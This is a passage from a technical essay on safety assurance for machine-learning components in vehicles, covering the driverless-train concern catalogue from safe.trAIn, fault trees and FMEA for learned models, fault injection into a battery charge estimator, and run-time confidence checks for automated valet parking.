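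The two structures therefore have complementary weaknesses, and a project can combine them. The SMIRK team used AMLAS together with ISO 21448 and found the two compatible. They used ISO 21448 to keep the whole system in view, including the radar and the brakes, and AMLAS to specify the evidence for the learned component.

The two arguments can share one safety case. In the labelling example, the row for wrong labels could cite the label checks from the data stage as evidence for the countermeasure, and the verification results for half-hidden people as evidence of its effect. If a verification failure matched no row, the team would look for a new cause. Combining the arguments adds considerable work, because even SMIRK, which was limited to an empty road, needed a large safety case, and the team has to update both structures whenever the model changes.

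The combination would also help developers justify their data requirements from a safety perspective, which Paterson and colleagues leave as an open question. A team can more easily defend a requirement to label every person, however little of them is visible, when it can name the error the requirement prevents and show how often that error occurred without it.

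## Driverless trains and the attempt to list every cause

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, say it is unclear whether even the safety case for SMIRK is complete. Their own German project, safe.trAIn, dealt with a driverless regional train on open track, where people, cars or fallen trees may be in the way. The project ran from 2022 to 2024 with 16 partners and a budget of 23 million euros.

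The train would have no driving staff on board. A control centre could intervene, but the train would have to detect obstacles by itself, and the partners assumed that this required machine learning. According to DIN's *safe train*, the partners developed the system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The project therefore tests how to argue that such a train is safe, but it provides no operating record.

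### As good as a driver

The partners wanted the system to be as safe overall as a human driver. In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) translates this into a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss at most one obstacle in 100. The target is set per obstacle instead of per hour because regional trains seldom meet obstacles.

European rules allow simpler approval for a computer vision system if its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. But Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that few measurements of drivers' obstacle detection were public. They published 711 measurements of reaction time and distance to the obstacle from controlled experiments with different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. Their data appeared in April 2025, after the project had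 ended. The project had taken its 1 per cent from an earlier risk study and further analysis.

### From a catalogue to checkable requirements

The partners' method for the AI components comes from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* by Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024). An AI safety concern is an underlying weakness, specific to AI, that may make a system less safe. Some concerns are root causes in Burton's sense, such as inaccurate labels. Others are insufficiencies, such as a lack of robustness, or lapses in the work, such as poor documentation. The method has four steps:

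1. Experts in AI, safety and railways start from a published catalogue, keep the concerns that apply to their system and add any others they know of.
2. They break each concern down into goals that fit the system. "Robust" might become "robust against fog and droplets on the lens".
3. For each goal they write verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or does not.
4. They measure, apply countermeasures and measure again until the component meets every requirement.

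The result is a table with a row for each combination of concern, development stage, goal, requirement and measure. Each row in Burton's table of causes starts from an error. Starting from a catalogue of concerns instead makes the team consider weaknesses that no test has exposed yet, but the rows don't show which errors a weakness produces, or how many. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not estimate the probability of harm.

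### Labels for the track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on the track detector, a model that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The train needs this information to tell an obstacle in its path from one beside it. The model learns from images in which somebody has marked the track, and one person may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure. For the concern "inaccurate data labels", the method leads to these requirements:

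| Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The labelling process produces accurate labels | The process follows quality guidelines; the labellers pass a test on them |
| The team has checked the labels and knows what wrong ones do to the model | An inspector reviews more than x per cent of the labels; wrong labels change performance by no more than a set amount |
| Software finds suspicious labels | The team corrects or removes every image that scores below a threshold |

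To find out what wrong labels do, the team trains the same type of model twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels it has deliberately altered. It then tests both models on accurately labelled images and requires that

$$|PI_{acc}(D_{test}) - PI_{inacc}(D_{test})| \le \epsilon$$

where $PI$ is a performance score, $D_{test}$ is the test data and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the team will accept.

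This experiment changes one cause and keeps everything else the same, unlike the development log of the stop-sign detector. Its result applies only to the kind of mistake the team has imitated. Schnitzer and colleagues note that neural networks are fairly robust to random labelling errors but may learn a wrong pattern from systematic ones. A team that shifts the labelled edges of the track at random might find little effect, even if its real labellers always leave out track overgrown with grass.

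Schnitzer and colleagues suggest scoring the detector by mean intersection over union, here between the track area it marks and the true track area, but this score gives too little weight to distant track. On a straight, level line, the track looks narrower and shorter the farther away it is. If the camera sees the track from 10 metres onwards, a simple calculation (not theirs) shows that everything beyond 100 metres makes up only 1 per cent of the track's pixels. A detector that marked the track perfectly up to 100 metres and missed it completely beyond that would still score 0.99. Yet a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop. A requirement that used this score would need separate thresholds for different distances.

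Neither x nor ε has a value in the example. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to the experts on each project. They warn that a fixed threshold for a single component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

### Simulated images

Real images of people and heavy objects in front of trains are scarce, so developers add simulated ones. A model may then perform well on simulated images but badly on real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues derive two requirements from this concern. The model's scores on real and simulated images must differ by no more than a set amount, and its internal activity must be similar for both. To check the second requirement, the team records how strongly the artificial neurons respond to each set of images and compares the two distributions.

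They considered the scores insufficient on their own because the scores depend heavily on which images the team compares, so they added the comparison of internal activity. The real and simulated images must also match in weather, objects and other content, or the comparison will pick up those differences. This is hard to arrange for the scenes that matter most, such as children on the track, because the team simulates those scenes for lack of real images.

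At the end of the project, Zeller and Schnitzer reported that safe.trAIn had been unable to demonstrate the absence of this problem, and that they knew of no publication that had. Its row in the table was complete, with goals, requirements and metrics, but the evidence was missing.

### What the project could demonstrate

The project's list has 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of them, including performance analyses for overfitting, expert reviews for poor design choices, and trials on the target computer for hardware problems. They do not give the thresholds or the results. The other five are more informative:

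| Concern | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with simulated data | Not demonstrated | No sufficient method known |
| Unreliability in rare or ambiguous situations | Not demonstrated | Needs a way to find these situations and a reliable detector for unfamiliar ones |
| Poor estimates of uncertainty | Not demonstrated | Outside the project's work |
| Changes in the input data over time | Not demonstrated | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them |
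| Changes in what the inputs mean | Excluded | Obstacles assumed to stay much the same |

The four concerns without a demonstration all affect how well good test results carry over to conditions unlike the tests. A cause missing from the list would probably do the most harm in those conditions, which is also where the argument is weakest.

Zeller and Schnitzer justify the exclusion by saying that humans will not evolve within the lifetime of a train, but the things people ride and leave on level crossings do change. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many image collections lack, in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). Scooters could instead be classed as a change in the input data, but the project did not demonstrate a countermeasure for that concern either.

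### Faults and insufficiencies in one tree

The list covers weaknesses of AI, but a train can also miss an obstacle because a camera breaks. Engineers traditionally analyse such failures with a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top and work down to its causes, joining them with OR where one cause is enough and with AND where several must coincide. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, and the trees connect through the components' inputs and outputs. If the manufacturer changes the camera, the engineers replace only the camera's tree.

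Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* extends this to a component fault and deficiency tree. A deficiency combines an insufficiency with the condition that triggers it, such as poor detection of dark shapes together with darkness. The tree includes deficiencies, ordinary faults, and the measures that mitigate either.

His case study is the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle described in *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021). A person steers it by remote control, but it can override the commands and brake for an obstacle. It measures short distances with simple sensors and uses a neural network to recognise objects in camera images. The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Each component in the design model, from the motors back to the sensors, received a tree element. The next step was to find the minimal cut sets,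 the smallest combinations of faults and deficiencies that can cause a hazard. If a deficiency of the neural network forms a cut set by itself, nothing else in the vehicle compensates for it, and the engineers know where a countermeasure is missing.

Zeller reports that combining faults and deficiencies in one model, tied to the design, kept the analysis consistent with the vehicle and helped system engineers and safety experts talk to each other. Different experts could build separate elements, reuse them and refine them gradually. He also says that working component by component helps experts identify causes systematically. This last benefit is plausible, but the case study shows only that the method is feasible. It includes no count of the causes the experts found or missed.

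He leaves some problems open. Merging an insufficiency with its trigger is sometimes too coarse, because one insufficiency can have many triggers. Different driving situations can lead to different hazards, which makes the tree more complex. There was also no method yet for assigning probabilities to deficiencies. Engineers can look up how often a type of camera breaks, but the probability that a detector overlooks someone depends on the weather, the person and the place.

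A fault tree also has to distinguish brief errors from long ones, since a train can tolerate an error that lasts one frame but not one that lasts a minute. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) adapt fault trees to do this by using patterns of successive errors as nodes.

### A small tree for a missed obstacle

Suppose a train has one camera, a detector and a monitor that should stop the train when the detector errs. In words, the tree is:

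- The train misses an obstacle if
  - the camera fails, OR
  - the detector errs AND the monitor fails to notice.

There are two minimal cut sets. One contains only the camera's failure, and the other contains the failures of both the detector and the monitor. Suppose the camera fails in 0.01 per cent of encounters with an obstacle, the detector errs in 2 per cent, and the monitor would fail to notice an error in 10 per cent. If the detector and monitor fail independently, they fail together in 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 per cent of encounters. Adding the camera's 0.01 per cent gives 0.21 per cent, which is below the target of 1 per cent.

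Now suppose that fog affects both of them. In the next table, the overall rates for the detector and the monitor are the same as before:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Detector errs | Monitor fails | Both, as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4% | 40% | 90% | 1.44% |
| No fog | 96% | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.03% |
| Overall | 100% | 2% | 10% | 1.47% |

The two now fail together about seven times as often, and the train does not meet the target. Testing the detector and the monitor separately would not reveal this, because their overall failure rates have not changed. Fog is only one possible shared cause. Both models may have learned from the same images with the same labelling mistakes, or may depend on the same dirty lens.

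Engineers can repair the tree by adding "fog blinds both" as its own branch under the OR, but they can do this only for shared causes they know about. The safe.trAIn design reduces the problem by pairing a camera and neural network with a laser scanner and non-AI detector. This protects against wrong labels, but less well against fog, which also weakens a laser scanner. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, relies on statistical independence between redundant channels to reduce the probability of missing an obstacle. Such a design needs as much evidence for the channels' independence as for the detectors.

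### Failure modes of a learned component

Failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component's possible failures and works forward to their consequences, the reverse of a fault tree. Engineers score each failure for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting it, and combine the scores into a priority number. The method is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no parts with recognisable jobs.

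One solution is to analyse how the model was made. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) adapts the method to machine learning, and cites an annex of ISO 21448 that describes the need to analyse the training process. Another is to classify the model's outputs. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, distinguish four ways in which an output can contribute to a hazard:

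| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from development | A lane detector correctly locates old markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| Not expected | A drone turns left to avoid an aircraft, usually a good choice, where the rules require a right turn | A detector overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

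The accurate outputs are a problem for any argument that starts from AI errors. The lane detector makes no error by the standard of its labels when it finds the old markings, so engineers who examine only wrong outputs would not look for a cause. Similarly, a railway track detector might correctly mark all the track at a junction while the train searches for obstacles on the branch it will not take. To find such cases, engineers have to ask what information the train needs as well as whether the model's output is correct. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their classification is complete.

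### Three ways to miss a cause

The catalogue may be incomplete, and its history shows how provisional it is. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), from the car supplier Bosch, gave an early list of nine concerns, which Abrecht and colleagues later reworked into 14. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 and describes the list as preliminary. The train project removed three of these 24 (an inappropriate degree of automation, harm to privacy, and deliberately corrupted training data) and added one, problems with integration, for a total of 22.

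These numbers show that experts were still rearranging and adding to the list after several years. Some of the growth comes from dividing broad concerns into narrower ones, so the numbers don't measure how many causes the earlier lists had missed. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists may be incomplete and advise each project to extend them.

A project can also apply a good catalogue incompletely. "Lack of robustness" is on every relevant list, but a team still has to decide what the model should be robust against. For the track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues name sensor noise, poor light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. They concede that it is difficult to show that this list is complete. They exclude deliberate attacks with manipulated images because the project's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely. If that rating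 is wrong, a well-known cause of errors will have no countermeasure.

How thoroughly a team works through the list also matters. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues tried out the 24-entry catalogue on a system that detects faults in power lines, using three interview sessions that lasted four hours in total. That is an average of ten minutes per entry if they considered all of them.

Finally, causes can interact. Suppose people label the real images of the track and mark only the rails, while a simulator labels its own images and marks the whole track structure. Each set of labels is accurate by its own rule, so checking the labels reveals no errors. The simulated images may also look perfectly realistic. Yet the model learns two definitions of "track" and may switch between them when a real scene resembles the simulation.

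Countermeasures also interact. Schnitzer and colleagues warn, for example, that training for robustness can reduce a model's overall performance. A team using a table with one concern per row has no particular reason to look at combinations. The 22 concerns form 231 possible pairs, too many to study in depth, so engineers would have to choose the pairs that share data, sensors or people.

### How much such analyses find

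The obvious way to judge a method is to compare the causes it identified with those that later led to harm. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that this would require studying a system over its lifetime, and that researchers usually compare methods with each other instead. Such comparisons show which method finds more causes, but not what share of all causes either one finds.

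Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA, which looks for unsafe control commands. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven to analyse a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The methods differed significantly in how many distinct safety requirements the students identified and in how long the work took. STPA yielded more requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

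The choice of method therefore affects what a team finds, at least among students analysing conventional software. The experiment counted requirements without comparing them with a complete list, so even the best group may have missed many.

Sulaman compared failure modes and effects analysis with STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that they gave similar results. Their agreement is reassuring only if the analysts did not overlook the same things.

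*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the results of two hazard analyses at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, both with each other and with risks identified by looking back at what had gone wrong. A railway could use the same design, but there is hardly any past experience with driverless regional trains on open track for the second comparison.

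### Arguing with an incomplete list

Since nobody can show that the list is complete, developers need ways to find missing causes or to limit the damage they do. One is to have several teams analyse the system independently. The overlap between their results even gives a rough estimate of what they have all missed, using a formula that biologists use to count animals:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

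Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of causes the two teams find, and $m$ is the number they have in common. If one team finds 40 causes, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimate is 50 causes in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find. If there are ten more causes that nobody in the field has thought of, the formula still gives 50. Two teams that start from the same catalogue will also have more causes in common than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low.

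Each extra analysis takes a lot of time and experienced safety experts. Hong (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, says this is partly why developers of machine-learning products seldom do even one. Hong proposes using language models for part of an STPA, with people checking the critical steps. That could make a further analysis practical, but two analyses by the same language model would not be independent.

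Teams can also work backwards from failures in tests. The train project's software stored inputs that the model had handled badly for developers to reuse. Schnitzer and colleagues add a deliberate search for unknown conditions that reduce performance, and require the model to reach a set score on the examples this search finds. Sometimes examining the model reveals a possible cause before any failure occurs. In one of the project's tests, the ideas "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails" contributed equally to the model's category "obstacle". Zeller takes this as a sign that the model was responding to something the scenes had in common, perhaps the rails themselves. Working backwards finds only causes that a test has triggered, and a cause missing from the list is likely to be missing from a virtual test field for the same reason.

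The team can measure the remaining errors without knowing their causes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the train misses no more than 1 per cent of obstacles, the team needs 299 independent, representative encounters without a miss. This result puts an upper limit on the combined effect of all causes, listed or not, under the tested conditions. It is much less useful for finding a particular rare cause. An unlisted weakness that causes one miss in every 1,000 encounters has only about a one in four chance of showing up in 299 tests. If it goes undetected, it may become a serious problem on a line where its trigger is more common.

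Some safeguards work whatever caused the error. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train that has a map of where to expect signals. If its AI does not detect a signal at one of these places, a safety shield stops the train, whether the cause was fog, a wrong label or something nobody had thought of. Where the shield does not apply, the train can still run past a signal that its AI misses. Obstacles are harder to guard against in this way because no map shows where the next tree will fall. A lower speed helps when the train detects an obstacle late, but not when it never detects it. Caution can also make a train less useful. In one configuration without the shield, false detections of stop signals kept the simulated train perfectly safe but prevented it from making progress.

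Monitoring trains in service may reveal causes of error that all the earlier steps missed. The partners tried software that flags objects outside the conditions the designers had described, and it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) calls for a continuous cycle in which developers revise the model, test it and reassess its safety, so they can change both the train and the safety argument after a new discovery.

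Regional trains, however, meet few obstacles. If each of 100 trains met one a year, the fleet would need three years to collect 299 encounters, and a weakness that causes a miss in one of every 1,000 encounters would do so about once in ten years. Without a driver, there may also be nobody to report that a person jumped clear just in time, so the operator would need a second sensor or a trackside camera to learn of misses that did not end in a collision.

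## Battery charge estimation and the deliberate injection of faults

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI component that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, or the remaining charge as a percentage of full capacity. The component's inputs are voltage, current and temperature, far fewer than a train's obstacle detector uses. All seven researchers work at RISE, the Swedish institute that also helped build SMIRK.

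No sensor measures a battery's state of charge directly, so conventional estimators add up the current flowing in and out, infer the charge from the voltage at rest, or use a physical model of the cell. Estimation is hard because a battery's behaviour changes with age and temperature. Skoglund said in an interview with Min (2025), published in *Your electric car doesn’t use AI for battery charging yet*, that a learned model could capture ageing and wear that are hard to track with traditional methods. According to Min, the industry has been slow to adopt such models because of the risk of fire.

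### How a wrong estimate causes harm

If a battery is full but the estimate is 90 per cent, the car may keep charging it. Overcharging heats the cells and decomposes the electrolyte. In extreme cases it leads to thermal runaway, in which the heat feeds further reactions and the battery can catch fire. Skoglund and colleagues therefore concentrate on estimates that are too low, which they link to the most severe hazard, battery gas entering the passenger compartment.

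*Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (2018), by the US road safety agency NHTSA, contains two separate analyses of a generic battery system. In the first, a charge estimate that is too low, frozen, intermittent or missing can lead to overheating, while one that is too high causes no hazard. The analysts also rated overheating while a car charges unattended in a home garage. They assigned it level B if fire alarms alert the people in the house and level C if nothing does, on ISO 26262's scale from A to D (most demanding).

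The second analysis adds the hazard that draining a battery too far and then recharging it can also cause a thermal event. Overestimating the charge could contribute to this by letting the car run the battery below its safe minimum, and can also leave the driver stranded. Rivian warned owners in its *SOC Imbalance SMS* that the range estimate could drop very fast below 20 per cent charge. Rivian blamed software calibration, and the message does not mention AI.

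### Dividing one system between the standards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies where safety depends on using complex sensors and processing to understand the situation around the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues consider it unnecessary for a battery estimator, which has no camera, radar or laser scanner. By contrast, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses all three standards for an automated-driving feature.

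Of the two remaining standards, ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and everything in it that is not AI, including conventional pre-processing inside the AI system. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Application to generic rechargeable energy storage systems* already gives engineers guidance for this part. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained model.

A model trained on too few cold batteries has a functional insufficiency even if every sensor works. If the developers leave out ISO 21448, they still have to look for triggering conditions, such as an old battery on a freezing morning, as part of their work under ISO/PAS 8800.

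The boundary between the standards is a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that can block the AI component's output. Engineers can develop this monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262, which would be very difficult to do with a neural network. Skoglund and colleagues caution that the AI component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor handles every way the component can fail. Their own monitor uses voltage and temperature and handles only some failures, chiefly those that could lead to thermal runaway.

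To find out what remains for the AI component, the researchers treat the estimator as a sensor. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures: values out of range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. The researchers assign each of the standard's measures against these failures to either the monitor or the AI component. The measures assigned to the AI component are detecting abnormal estimates during operation, testing the model with known input patterns, and checking that the inputs are within range. The researchers also add two causes of error that a conventional sensor does not have: poor training data and training data that no longer match the batteries in use.

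Engineers also need to check that the monitor is independent of the model. During charging, the monitor could stop the current when the voltage reaches its limit, regardless of the model's estimate. But if both use the same voltage sensor and it reads too low, the model may underestimate the charge while the monitor's reading stays within the limit. Only the temperature would then reveal the problem, possibly late. NHTSA's first analysis found no hazard in a low voltage reading. Engineers would have to revisit such a finding when they add a learned estimator that depends on voltage.

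### Fault injection step by step

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault and observing what happens. For an input signal, the method has five steps:

1. Choose a fault model, a simplified description of how the signal goes wrong. A stuck-at fault, for example, holds one bit permanently at 0 or 1.
2. Run the component on unaltered data and record its estimates.
3. Apply the fault to a copy of the data and run the component again.
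4. Measure how far the two sets of estimates differ. Since nothing else has changed, the fault caused the difference.
5. Compare the resulting error with the largest error that the vehicle can safely tolerate.

Engineers can also inject faults into physical hardware with radiation or electromagnetic interference. Skoglund and colleagues altered the data in software before each run, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. They carried out the first four steps but set no safety limit for the fifth.

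Skoglund and colleagues tested a model from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021). The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of readings in order. It takes 300 readings of each signal, covering about 30 seconds, and produces one estimate of the battery's charge. Wong and colleagues trained it on six mixed driving cycles at each of three temperatures. At 25°C, the temperature Skoglund and colleagues chose, its average error on test data was 1.17 percentage points.

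The data came from *LG 18650HG2 Li-ion Battery Data* (Kollmeyer, Vidal and colleagues, 2020), which records tests of a single brand-new cell in a temperature-controlled chamber. The model was trained only on data from discharging, although overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results also illustrate what would happen during charging, and point out that an estimate could already be too low when charging begins.

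### Which bits matter

The software scales each reading to a number between 0 and 1 and stores it in 64 bits. Bit 1 holds the sign, bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets the number's order of magnitude, and the other 52 hold its digits. The researchers held one bit at a time at a constant value throughout a discharge. They left out the first two bits because changing them could produce numbers large enough to trigger errors in the program. Applying two fault types to each of the remaining 62 bits in three signals gave 372 different faults.

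Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. This order could not have been predicted from the inputs alone, because holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other signals, yet the temperature faults changed the estimates least.

The effect also depended on how full the battery was. When the researchers held exponent bits at 1, voltage faults had their greatest effect below about 44 per cent charge, current faults above about 73 per cent, and temperature faults below about 33 per cent. Voltage faults had more effect at low charge because bit 11 is already 1 while the scaled voltage is above 0.5, so holding it at 1 changes nothing until the voltage falls below that. A test on a nearly full battery would therefore have missed the problem with voltage faults.

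The structure of these numbers also indicates which countermeasure would work. The table is a calculation from the number format, not a result of the study:

| Fault | Effect on the scaled reading | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 12 held at 1, reading between 0.5 and 1 | Doubles, to 1 or more | Range check |
| Bit 11 held at 1, reading between 0.25 and 0.5 | Quadruples, to 1 or more | Range check |
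| Bit 11 held at 0, reading between 0.5 and 1 | Falls to a quarter | Comparison with a second sensor or copy |
| Any of bits 3 to 8 held at 0 | Falls almost to 0 | Comparison with a second sensor or copy |
| Any of bits 22 to 64 held at 0 or 1 | Changes by less than 0.1 per cent | Probably none |

A range check is easy to build, but it would miss the faults that are probably more dangerous. An almost empty battery normally gives a voltage reading close to 0 on this scale, so a faulty reading near 0 may well make the model's estimate too low. Skoglund and colleagues report only the size of each deviation, not its direction, so their results do not show whether this happens.

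The last row contains 43 of the 62 bits. If a team reported that most injected faults were harmless, that result would mainly reflect the number format. A useful ranking has to account for how likely each fault is and how much harm it can do.

Min reports that even minor corruption of the inputs made the estimates deviate significantly. Each fault changed only one bit, but faults in the exponent changed readings by a factor of two or more. A conventional estimator that adds up current readings would also go badly wrong if those readings were doubled. The experiment supports the need for a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues did not inject the same faults into a conventional estimator, so their results do not show that the AI component is less robust than the method it would replace.

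### From a deviation to a safety limit

As an example with invented figures, suppose the car stops charging when the estimate reaches 100 per cent, and the battery can safely take 5 per cent more than its rated capacity. To keep charging safe, the estimate must then be no more than 5 percentage points too low near full charge.

The study's deviations cannot be compared directly with such a limit because they are measured from the model's own estimates on clean data. If the clean estimate is 2 points too low and a fault lowers it by another 4, the total error of 6 points exceeds the limit, although the deviation of 4 does not. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing forecasts from both clean and corrupted data with the same true values.

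Averaging can also hide a dangerous error. Skoglund and colleagues summarise each run by its root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight but still averages over the whole discharge. An estimate that is 20 points too low for one twentieth of the run and unaffected for the rest has a root mean squared error of about 4.5 points. The team would need to apply the limit to each estimate near full charge, and only to errors in the dangerous direction.

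How long a fault lasts also matters. A battery that charges fully in an hour gains about 0.8 percentage points in 30 seconds, so a single wrong estimate does little harm. Permanent faults are therefore a sensible place to start.

### How complete the list can be

The experiment is almost exhaustive for single stuck bits in this model's inputs, but real sensors fail in other ways. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) lists eight types of sensor fault: wrong gain, offset, stuck-at, delay, noise, lost data packets, drift and spikes. Even a sensor frozen at 3.7 volts differs from a stuck bit, which leaves the other 63 bits of the number free to change. In the experiment, the researchers also altered the readings after scaling, so the injected faults resemble damaged computer memory more than a broken sensor. The researchers plan to study further failure modes and to test the monitor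 itself.

With only three signals, a much fuller search is feasible. Eight fault types on three signals make 24 single faults, and there are 192 ways for two signals to fail at once. A computer could run all of them with different sizes, starting points and temperatures. A reviewer could then check whether the team had tested every listed fault on every input, and could dispute the list itself, which is short enough to read.

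For a camera, an equally thorough search would cover only part of the problem. *FaultGene* (2026) tests a driving system by introducing equipment faults: it delays sensor data, misaligns sensors and flips bits in the processors. But a camera that works perfectly can still record a pedestrian in a dark coat or an unfamiliar type of scooter, and no list of signal faults includes such cases.

The battery estimator also has an open environment, though a smaller one. Its three signals come from batteries that differ in age, manufacture and past use, and the model receives no direct measurement of these differences. Two batteries of different ages might produce similar readings for 30 seconds while holding different amounts of charge. The training data came from one new cell, so they contain little of the ageing that Skoglund hopes AI will capture.

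A second model by Wong and colleagues, trained on batteries intended for cleaning equipment, shows how much the choice of cells can matter. Its root mean squared error was below 1 percentage point for five combinations of battery type and test, but above 3 points for the two combinations with only one cell in the training data. Fault injection would not have revealed this weakness, because it compares the model's estimates with and without a fault. A model that underestimated the charge of every old battery by 10 points would show no deviation until someone injected a fault. To find that error, the team would have to test the model on old batteries with a known charge.

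## Automated valet parking and checks while the system runs

Testing old cells would extend the battery estimator's safety argument to cover them, but a car in service also has to detect when its battery is older than any the developers tested. After release, the developers no longer choose the weather, the roads or how people use the car.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a run-time check of these conditions for automated valet parking. The driver leaves the car in a handover area, and the car plans a path to a free space and drives itself there. If its object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance, the car makes an emergency stop. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

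### From the hazard to the operating conditions

The analysis starts with a diagram of the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each one depends on. This gives broad classes for the operational design domain (ODD), such as weather and lighting. To find the specific conditions that matter, the two researchers follow the events before and after a hazard. For the hazard that the car fails to detect an object adequately, the chain is:

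| Event | Place in the chain | Conditions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | Before the hazard | Open or closed car park; drivers and pedestrians |
| The car has to detect it | Before the hazard | Rain, fog, snow, lighting, position of the sun, speed, curves and slopes |
| The car has to brake | After the hazard | Wet, snowy or sandy surface; speed |
| The car hits the object | After the hazard | Who is in the way; speed |

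The road surface is on the list because it affects braking. An analysis of the detector alone would probably have left it out, since wet asphalt may not make pedestrians harder to detect.

Each condition then gets a unit and numerical ranges. Fog has five classes, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres, and rain is classed as heavy at 0.77 centimetres an hour or more. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits by training decision trees on simulated drives to produce rules for when the car is inside its ODD.

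The published rules need an engineer's review before anyone uses them. Two rules for 60 km/h in dry weather have the same lighting, fog and sun angle, but one places the car outside the ODD and the other places it inside. Two other rules cover very heavy rain at that speed. If their fog values are visibility in metres, as in the list of ranges, the car is inside the ODD when visibility is 2,615 metres or less and outside it when visibility is better. A speed of 60 km/h is also unusually fast for a car park.

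### Confidence during the drive

The conditions are inputs to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its inputs. The researchers derive the first network from a fault tree, and experts fill in the tables, which the researchers can later correct with simulation data. They use further networks to rate three kinds of evidence in the safety case: the training data, the model's robustness and the tests. The robustness network includes the model's uncertainty, which the researchers estimate by running the model repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random.

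While the car drives, it enters the conditions it observes, $e$, and the network updates the probability of the claim in question, $q$:

$$P(q \mid e) = \frac{P(q, e)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose experts put the chance of correct detection at 0.90 in light fog and 0.60 in thick fog (these numbers are invented). If the car's sensors indicate thick fog with probability 0.8 and light fog with probability 0.2, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66.

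A network can also represent one condition that affects several events. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop, so the two problems tend to coincide. If the network doesn't make both depend on rain, it will underestimate the risk, as the train's fault tree did before fog had its own branch.

The score for the training data also has a weakness. It is the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand nearly identical pictures of one pedestrian would score a perfect 1. Adding 10,000 pictures of empty car parks to a good dataset would lower its score, even though nothing useful had been removed.

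The evaluation is a demonstration in CARLA, a driving simulator. A script changed the weather while a simulated car with a camera and a laser scanner drove around, and the network calculated its confidence from conditions such as weather, road type and speed. This shows that the calculation can run inside a control loop. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not compare the confidence with the detector's actual misses, so we don't know whether a value of 0.66 means that the detector is right two thirds of the time. They could check this by grouping simulated encounters by confidence and counting the misses in each group. They also set no threshold below which the car should slow down or stop. A score based only on these conditions is also the same whether a pedestrian wears a bright coat or a dark one.

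### Two lines of argument

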